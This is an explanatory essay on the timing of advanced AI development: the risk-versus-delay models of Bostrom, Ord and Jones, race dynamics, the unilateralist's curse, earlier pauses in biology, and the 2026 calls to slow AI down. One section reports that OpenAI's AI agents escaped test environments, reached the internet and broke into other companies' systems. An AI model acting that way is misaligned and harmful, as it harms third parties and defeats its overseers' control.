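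MacAskill and Moorhouse do not claim that the fast decade would be worse overall than a century of normal progress. The fast decade would expose society to existing dangers for 90 fewer years, which at a state risk of 0.1% a year would lower the cumulative risk by about 9 percentage points. But with ten technological obstacles on the way, that benefit would disappear if haste raised the chance of failing each one by about 0.9 percentage points.

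Some people expect that nearly all these problems can wait. They reason that if AI has goals that are good for people, it can solve the rest, and if it doesn't, nothing else will matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some challenges can wait until AI is very capable. They see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, or for technology that could reshape people's preferences, because both will probably come late. They still want a few people to develop expertise in these areas early.

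Challenges other than an AI takeover, such as new weapons, the concentration of power and damage to people's ability to reason together, could arrive before the AI that might help with them. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country and then control the more capable AI that came later.

The best chance to deal with a challenge sometimes comes before the challenge itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse count rules for claiming resources in space and the legal rights of AI systems among such challenges. Negotiating a treaty can take years, and the parties may lose their reason to sign it. As long as neither the United States nor China knows which will develop superintelligence first, both could gain by agreeing that the winner will share power. Once one of them has won, it no longer has that reason to agree.

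Bunching is therefore a reason for early research on the dangers that can't wait, and for work on shared capacity. MacAskill and Moorhouse particularly recommend improving how people make decisions, because it would help with many challenges at once, including unforeseen ones. Developers could build AI tools that check arguments and make forecasts, and governments could let civil servants use the best available systems. People could also agree in advance on what would mark the start of the rapid period, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers.

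Slowing the most rapid part of the change would also give people more time for each decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that starting sooner might achieve this. If developers made more improvements to AI software now, fewer would remain for AI to make in a rush once it could do the research itself. The change would be spread over a longer period, giving people more time to use good AI advice before the later challenges arrived. However, the earliest challenges would come sooner, leaving less time to study them.

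## What a delay costs, and who bears the cost

Suppose two people agree that launching superintelligent AI today would carry a 50% risk of extinction, that each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk, and that other dangers add a state risk of 0.1% a year. The first person wants to maximize humanity's chance of survival. By the stopping rule, she should wait about 38 years, until the launch risk has fallen to 0.9%. The second wants people now alive to live as long as possible, and he expects a successful launch to give them about 1,400 more years each instead of 40. He should wait only about nine years and accept a risk of about 19%.

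Her plan gives humanity about a 95% chance of survival, and his gives about 80%. But at the current rate of 170,000 deaths a day, nearly 1.8 billion people would die between his launch date and hers. They agree about every risk but choose dates almost thirty years apart because they count different losses.

### A second of delay against a point of risk

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many fewer people would live if humanity settled the universe later than it could. It considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and assumes it contains about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. Each century of delay would then mean about 10²³ fewer lives, or more than ten trillion per second.

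The loss is far larger if computers can run human minds. Bostrom assumed that a computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating a brain takes about 10¹⁷. On those figures, each second of delay means about 10²⁹ fewer lives.

Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, although the argument seems to favor speed overwhelmingly. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last for years or decades. If the supercluster's resources stay usable for a billion years, wasting ten million of those years loses 1% of their value, as much as a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of never using them. He therefore concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

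Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the loss caused by delay. According to the EA Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, later writers usually mean the much greater loss from never expanding at all.

The calculation assumes that the future lives would be worth living and that creating more such lives makes the world better. It also gives each person's wellbeing the same weight, regardless of when they live or how many other people exist. Bostrom says some of these assumptions can be relaxed. For example, a modest discount on future wellbeing would still leave an enormous loss from delay.

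But even a modest discount greatly shortens the delay that a cut in risk can justify. Economists use the term "pure time preference" for caring less about wellbeing simply because it comes later. If someone discounts this way at a yearly rate r, and nearly all the value comes after the delay, a one-percentage-point cut in risk justifies a delay of only about 0.01/r years. That is ten years at a rate of 0.1% and six months at 2%. Someone with the 2% rate would reject many delays that Bostrom's argument supports, even if they accepted all his estimates.

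### When the end of humanity moves too

Bostrom compared a delay with a separate change in risk. Ord asked in 2024 what would follow if all progress jumped ahead by a year. The usual argument for advancing progress is that life tends to get better, so moving the whole curve of wellbeing a year earlier would leave people at almost every later date better off. Ord objects that the curve must end some day, and the end might also come a year earlier.

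Suppose humanity has five years left, and wellbeing would rise from 10 units in the first year to 14 in the last.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 60 |
| A year ahead, end date fixed | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 65 |
| A year ahead, end comes a year sooner | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 0 | 50 |

If the end date is fixed, humanity swaps a year at today's level for an extra year at the highest level. If the end comes a year sooner, humanity loses a year at today's level and gets nothing in return. Ord compares the second case to skipping an early track on an album that gets better as it goes on. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer good song.

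The death of the sun or a giant volcanic eruption would come on the same date whatever people did. Ord's examples of ends that could come sooner with faster progress include nuclear war, resource exhaustion and a slow decline into bureaucracy or decadence. A state risk fits neither pattern exactly, because a society that jumps ahead by a year skips a year of danger.

If p is the probability that the end date is fixed, the expected gain from jumping ahead is

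p × (wellbeing in the extra final year) − (wellbeing this year).

In the example this is 15p − 10, so the jump is worthwhile only if p is more than two-thirds. If the final years were ten times as good as the present one, a 10% chance of a fixed end would be enough. Ord thinks this is a promising way to rescue the case for progress, but a ceiling on progress like the one Christiano expects would limit how good the final years could be.

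Ord thinks economists have missed the problem because they usually model progress as continuing for ever, so there is always a better year to bring forward. This reminds him of a Ponzi scheme whose debts never fall due. Other models include pure time preference, which can justify bringing the good years forward even if there are fewer of them, but only by giving little weight to the people who live at the end. Ord finds that troubling and doubts that advocates of progress want to rely on it.

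He does not conclude that advancing progress is bad. His argument also does not support stagnation, since a society that progresses and eventually destroys itself may still have done better than one that never progressed.

*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, a blog post replying to Ord, argues that people should act as if the date of humanity's end is fixed, whatever the pace of progress. A civilisation that destroys itself has probably governed itself badly and ended early, before spreading far. One that lasts until some outside event ends it has probably achieved much more. So even if the two kinds of future are equally likely, most of the value lies in the second, where faster progress helps.

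The post also lists ways this could be wrong. If self-inflicted ends were, say, 15 times as likely as fixed ones, then by Ord's rule the final years would have to be more than 16 times as good as the present one for jumping ahead to be worthwhile. A more serious problem is that haste might make a self-inflicted end more likely. Jumping ahead gains at most one extra year at the highest level. If humanity could otherwise spend a million years at that level, an added extinction risk of one in a million would cancel the gain.

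Another reply rejects the assumption in Ord's example that the present year is good. Some people believe that the suffering of animals on factory farms outweighs the good in human lives, and that progress will eventually end factory farming. They would want to skip the current year even if humanity's end came sooner as a result. Ord accepted that this argument might be right but said it was very different from the usual case for progress.

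### People who may not live to see it

Long delays seem to do little harm in Bostrom's 2003 argument because it treats people as replaceable. If a cure for ageing comes a century late, everyone now alive will die without it, but later generations will benefit from it for almost as long as they would have without the delay.

On a person-affecting view, what matters is how well things go for particular people, and creating more happy people is not in itself an improvement. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that any policy with large effects on the future changes who will be conceived. A delay therefore makes hardly any future person worse off, because without it different people would have existed. Extinction would still be terrible, since everyone alive would lose perhaps 40 years on average, but they could lose far more by missing a cure for ageing. Bostrom concluded that anyone with this view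 would have to balance the danger of a catastrophe against the danger of dying of old age before a cure arrives.

Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence turns that remark into numbers. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful launch would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only alternative is never to launch, launching raises life expectancy whenever

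(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. The limit is about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, it would fall to 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

These limits are so high because the alternative is never having superintelligence. When people can wait for it to become safer, they should accept much less risk. The table shows the optimal wait in Bostrom's models when research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

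| What the model counts | 20% risk at the start | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| The same, discounted at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| The same, with life twice as good after launch | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, with each extra year worth slightly less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

At a starting risk of 5%, launching immediately is the best choice in all four versions. In the last row, people launch when the remaining risk is still about 20%.

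Surprisingly, discounting the future favours a longer wait before launch. Most of the extra years of life that a launch could bring are centuries away, so discounting reduces their value but hardly reduces the loss from dying at launch. If life would also be much better after a launch, some of the benefit comes immediately, and discounting can then favour launching sooner.

The last row uses a curvature of 0.26 for years of life, a figure Bostrom takes from health economics. In the simple choice between launching now and never, without discounting, that curvature lowers the limit only from 97% to 93%. A curvature of 0.9 would lower it to 30%. Health economists asked people about ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether the same pattern would hold over 1,400 years.

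The old and the young also have conflicting interests, which averages don't show. Under the model in the first row, with a 50% starting risk, someone who expects to live another ten years should want to wait about four months, while someone who expects another 60 years should want to wait nearly 13 years. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or miserable have reason to want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose. If a government gives extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice recommend, the best launch date is earlier.

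Bostrom considers the view that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and loses little by dying. This view would favour the young and a much later launch. He suspects that it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds said they would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

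How much people lose by waiting also depends on medicine. Bostrom calculates that if ordinary research were about to slow ageing by 90%, people would lose no more by waiting 50 years than they now lose by waiting ten, and a long delay could be best. One reader complained that Bostrom models the progress of AI safety in great detail but never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is.

### May one generation take the gamble?

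Much of the criticism of Bostrom's paper concerns what it leaves out. Jan Kulveit objected that a count of healthy years doesn't include everything people want, such as for their children to live happily and for the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. His models leave out concern for relatives, but the paper discusses it separately. Old people may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while young people may want an earlier one for their parents', and he suggests the two might roughly cancel out. He said he was exploring the implications of the person-affecting view without endorsing it, because it might be part of a more complicated view that is correct. He had also planned to analyze the question from the standpoint of minimizing existential risk, but set that aside.

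Another critic argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on slim hopes of immortality, since they were going to die too. If they had, humanity would probably be extinct by now. The critic thought that a policy analysis should at least begin by showing how much its conclusions depend on ignoring future people.

The highest risk worth taking in Bostrom's simple choice drops sharply if a person also values humanity's survival. Suppose humanity would survive without superintelligence, and a person values that survival as much as another 1,400 years of their own life. The limit then falls from 97% to 49%. If they value it ten times as much, the limit is 9%.

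It is unclear how much people care about future generations. One defender of Bostrom's approach cited survey evidence that people do not regard extinction as uniquely bad when asked directly, and argued that low birth rates and weak climate policy suggest the same. The critic replied that nearly any politician would be horrified to learn that everyone had become infertile, even if those already alive would be happy. Both could be right, because people may care much less about future generations than about their own families and still care enough to change the answer about whether to delay.

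The calculation also leaves out who gets the extra years. In a footnote, Bostrom says the risk could stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life would then narrowly pass his test, as a reader pointed out, though most people would find it monstrous.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks developers should need the support of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. He suspects most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey. Bostrom had told Kulveit that he was describing the consequences of different choices, regardless of who should make them. That describes the models fairly, but it means they can't justify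 a company taking the risk on everyone's behalf.

Kulveit also predicted that people would quote the paper as a general argument for acceleration. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, covered it in his newsletter, *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026), under a headline saying that superintelligence could save and extend lives, "so we should go for it", though a second line added that a pause near the end might make sense but would be risky.

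### How much risk more wealth is worth

Economists have asked how much danger people should accept in return for faster growth. In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), Charles Jones imagines an AI that speeds up growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year it runs, and a planner who decides how long to run it. According to Bostrom's summary of the results, how long the planner should run it depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more, and people should accept much more risk if the AI also lowers death rates.

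A simplified version shows why. In it, the AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. People can turn it off at any time and keep the gains. A year of life at today's standard of living is worth six times that year's consumption. The planner leaves the AI running as long as another year's growth adds more to expected wellbeing than the risk takes away.

| Curvature of utility, γ | Time the AI runs | Consumption at the end | Chance of extinction |
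|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.3 times today's | 2.4% |

Every row assumes the same growth and yearly danger. At a γ of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, so people keep gaining however rich they are. At higher values of γ, they soon have little left to gain but would still lose everything in an extinction. For the same reason, a society might spend more on safety as it gets richer.

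Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study an AI that takes over the main decisions in the economy. They expect economic growth could then approach 20% to 30% a year, the rate at which computing power has historically grown. At 25%, the economy would double about every three years. They ask how much extinction risk a planner should accept for such growth, and how much the planner should pay to reduce that risk.

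With the level of risk aversion that Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the planner would pay a great deal for safety, and might give up the technology altogether if the risk could not be eliminated. The planner accepts the risk only if wellbeing has no upper limit, and even then would pay heavily for safety. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world is spending far too little on AI safety. They add that the danger is greater than their model implies, because the model leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse.

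In the simplified example, the acceptable risk depends on whether wellbeing has an upper limit. At a γ of 2, even infinite consumption would raise wellbeing by only a sixth, so a planner should accept at most a 14% risk of extinction to get it. At a γ of 3, the maximum acceptable risk is about 8%. At a γ of 1, wellbeing has no upper limit, so enough consumption could justify any risk short of certain extinction.

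Longer lives change this result because a second century of life may be worth nearly as much as the first, whereas extra wealth adds little for people who are already rich. If the AI also doubled everyone's remaining years, and the planner did not discount those years, the highest acceptable risk would rise to 57% at a γ of 2 and 54% at a γ of 3, so the curvature of utility from consumption would hardly matter. Bostrom expects most of the gain to be extra years of life, which helps explain why he accepts such large risks.

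These higher limits apply only to a planner who counts nobody but the people now alive. If later generations count equally and the population stays the same size, longer lives don't increase the total number of years lived, because other people would otherwise have been born and lived those years. Extinction would also take away the years that later generations would have lived.

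## Whether anyone can set the pace

Someone who knew the best pace for humanity would still have to work out how to achieve it. A government or a company controls only its own behaviour, and its rivals will respond. An attempt to slow down can therefore do harm even if everyone would be safer at a slower pace.

Suppose a careful company could launch an advanced AI system today at a 10% risk of catastrophe, or study it for another year and launch at 8%. A less careful rival, whose system carries a 20% risk, is a few months behind. If the careful company waits and the rival doesn't, the risk is 20%. Waiting therefore lowers the average risk only if the rival is more than about 83% likely to wait too.

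### Races between companies and between states

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both compete than if they both cooperate.

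Whether a race takes this form depends on how much each side minds losing. Suppose two companies each value winning at 1 and a catastrophe at 0. If both go slowly, the risk of catastrophe is 5%, and if both race, it is 25%. In both cases, the companies are equally likely to win. If only one races, the risk is 20%, and the racer has a 90% chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. The table gives a company's expected payoff for three values it might place on losing without a catastrophe.

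| Value of losing safely | Both go slowly | It races alone | Both race | It slows alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

A company that cares only about winning should always race, and one that values losing safely at 0.9 should always go slowly. At 0.8, a company should go slowly only if it trusts its rival to do the same. With these numbers, the choice depends on trust whenever the value of losing safely is between about 0.62 and 0.86. Inspections can provide that trust. Below 0.62, a company would break an agreement to go slowly even if its rival kept to it, so the agreement would need penalties too.

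Governments may be harder to restrain, because some would regard a rival's victory as almost as bad as a catastrophe. Even so, bitter rivals have sometimes accepted limits they could check. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. But inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can tell what a data centre is computing.

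### The unilateralist's curse

A slowdown can fail even if nobody is racing. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described why in a 2016 paper on what they called the unilateralist's curse. If several groups can each take a step alone, and each honestly but imperfectly estimates the step's value, the group that overrates it most will decide for everyone.

Suppose an experiment would do harm equal to one standard deviation of the error in each group's estimate. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a single group would mistakenly go ahead 16% of the time. With five groups, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58%, and with ten it is 82%.

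The groups can avoid most of this danger by deciding together. If five groups vote and accept the majority's decision, the chance of a mistaken go-ahead falls to 3%. Even without a vote, a group that learns it is the only one that wants to proceed has some evidence that it is wrong. The curse also matters less when few groups can act. Many laboratories can alter a virus, but only a handful of companies can afford the largest AI training runs.

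The same arithmetic counts against giving everyone a veto. If any of five regulators could block a useful technology, the most pessimistic would decide.

### When the careful slow down and others do not

If a careful company slows down, customers, researchers and investors may move to a less careful one. The time gained by slowing down depends on the company's lead. Suppose it would reach a dangerous capability in 12 months and its nearest rival in 15. A six-week delay would give the world six more weeks before anyone has the capability, but a one-year delay would add only three months, because the rival would get there first and choose the safeguards.

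A company acting alone can therefore delay a technology by no more than its lead over its competitors. But if the leading company speeds up by a year, the technology arrives a year earlier, and the company doesn't need anyone else to agree.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If he is right, one American company acting alone could gain a few months, and all of them together could gain up to about a year.

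Slowing the followers as well would gain more. Followers partly copy the leader, so they may slow down when it does. Governments can also restrict their access to chips. Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls while it seeks China's cooperation. The controls would protect or widen American companies' lead, and the companies might use that lead to work on safety.

### Stored-up computing power

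Computing power can accumulate during a pause and make later progress more abrupt. Suppose the computing power available to AI developers quadruples every year, and a government bans larger training runs for two years. If it then lifts the ban all at once, the next system could use 16 times as much computing power as the last, and nobody would have studied a system between those sizes.

The ban might also do little to delay the systems for which delay mattered most. If arrival dates depended only on computing power, a system needing four times the old amount would arrive a year late, but one needing 64 times as much would not be delayed.

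This is mainly an argument against lifting a ban all at once. If the government instead raised the limit fourfold each year, every later system would arrive two years late, but at the same intervals as before. Developers would also buy fewer chips if they expected to leave them idle. The difficulty would be political, because owners of idle data centres would have a reason to lobby for the limit to rise faster. Gan's result in favour of an early pause does not account for any extra danger from abrupt steps.

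### Limits on speeding up

Speeding up doesn't need rivals to cooperate, but it has other limits. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists reported in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In many fields, keeping progress at its old rate takes more and more effort. Extra money can't quickly produce extra scientists, so part of it raises pay or draws people away from other research.

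Slow stages limit the benefit of faster ones. If a fraction f of a project's time can't be shortened, and the rest goes k times as fast, the whole project goes

1 / (f + (1 − f)/k)

times as fast. When a quarter of the time is fixed, making everything else ten times as fast only triples the overall speed, and no improvement elsewhere can more than quadruple it.

Haste can also cause accidents that lead to delays. OpenAI had to rebuild much of its research computing in 2026 after losing control of some of its AI agents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that meeting stricter standards brought significant costs and delayed frontier research.

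### Two pauses in biology

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They asked scientists worldwide to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, into bacteria. The request had no legal force, but Berg later recalled that researchers everywhere followed it.

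The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, around 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to let most of the work resume under safeguards that matched its risk, including sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They kept the most dangerous experiments off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines on this basis in June 1976.

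In those seven months, scientists produced a set of rules but little new evidence about the danger. That evidence came once research resumed. In the late 1970s, American government scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found it much less infectious in that form than as an ordinary virus. Officials began relaxing the guidelines in 1979.

Conditions in 1974 also favoured cooperation. The field was small, its leading researchers knew one another, and there was hardly any industry with products to sell.

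The second pause lasted much longer but covered much less of the world. In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or easier for mammals to catch through the air. It asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause halted 21 projects, though the National Institutes of Health later allowed ten to continue. It did not bind scientists funded by other governments or private sources.

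The government used the time to commission a long assessment of risks and benefits from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The consultants found too little data on human error in laboratories to predict how often accidents would happen. A federal advisory board concluded that only a small part of the research was dangerous enough to need extra oversight. The government allowed funding again in December 2017, after just over three years, under a new review system.

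The government now had a procedure, but it still didn't know the accident rate because nobody had been collecting the data. The dispute also continued. Critics complained that the reviews were secret, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension of funding for this kind of dangerous research.

### Calls to slow AI in 2026

The signatories of the July statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a slowdown, because the world currently lacks them. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were among the signatories. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

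*How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures Project, defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given capability level arrives, in one country or worldwide. The group's plan for delaying superintelligence begins with an international agreement, but the group acknowledges that domestic rules might have to come first.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further on 12 September and called for slower progress now. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. He compares studying the models of that period to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models are capable enough to show what goes wrong, so he believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This is his answer to the problem of early ignorance that Collingridge described.

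Amodei proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company, with access like an employee's, and check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic adopted this step at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian countries, above all China.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the commentator Alberto, lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the supporters. Altman also promised to admit independent evaluators.

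Late in 2026, thezvi wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs were letting evaluators in but not giving them all the access the labs had promised. That promise matters because agreements between rivals depend on inspection, but companies also have trade secrets to protect.

### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI paused training twice after its AI agents escaped restricted test environments and, in the most serious case, broke into other companies' systems. In the first pause, announced in August, it stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold longer, until 28 August according to its *Path to Astra*. Help Net Security reports that engineers used the time to strengthen the test environments and expand monitoring.

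Those repairs did not prevent another escape, which led to a second pause in September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October. OpenAI had teams of its own AI agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them reach the internet, and OpenAI then fixed these.

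Eleven days of work revealed specific dangers that nobody had known about, which supports Amodei's claim that researchers can now use extra time well. But the work dealt with containing the agents, and did much less to explain why they attacked systems they had no permission to enter. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had also separately found several flaws in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the repairs.

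Rivals kept launching models while OpenAI was paused. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into the second pause, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). The release shows that competition for customers continued, but it is little evidence of how fast Anthropic was training its next model.

On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had itself postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models to working on safety and related tasks, and that more than a hundred other employees were to follow. The company had also dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. The delay was due to run into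 January, so nobody can yet judge its full effect.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, says the company is pausing some internal training and holding back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass humans. Neither the pauses nor the proposal committed OpenAI to matching Anthropic's six weeks.

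Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his group's model slightly underestimates the effect. Amodei is concerned with how far the delay sets Anthropic back in the race, while Lifland is estimating its effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can start its next training run with better methods. Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research will make up some, but by no means all, of the lost time.

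Restricting how companies use new models could achieve more. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes Anthropic's plan to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on improving later ones. If the company kept to this rule while AI takes over AI research, Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The legal waiting period that Amodei proposes, initially 60 to 90 days, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are median results from an uncertain model, but they suggest that how a company slows down can matter more than how long each pause lasts.

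### Whether governments will take part

In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build AI safely. Thezvi asks whether Amodei would still oppose a pause that included every relevant country, since the first reason would no longer apply.

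Lifland would rather stop AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing to China. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, even with AI helping safety researchers. No American lead is that long, so he believes an international agreement is probably necessary. If Amodei is right that a year or two would be enough, domestic rules might provide much of that time.

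President Trump opposes a slowdown of either kind. Alberto reports that he rejected Amodei's proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) adds that companies' desire for profit is another obstacle, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

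Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models. A company can hold back a product it considers unsafe, but its decision doesn't restrain a rival that judges the danger differently, which is the problem the unilateralist's curse describes.

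Competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement among competitors to hold back products might break it. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination will need government support. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper on how AI developers could stop together, describes four possible schemes: developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves when to pause, share an auditor whose findings would stop them all, or be legally required to stop. The pauses of 2026 were of the first kind.

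Governments have so far done more to encourage monitoring than to limit speed. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord on safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). In November, six countries and ten AI companies backed the "Paris call", a declaration on AI safety that included promises of independent testing and early warnings. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed it.

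After a meeting on 3 December, the companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These commitments don't limit how fast anyone may develop AI, but auditors with enough access could provide some of the verification that a later agreement on pace would need.
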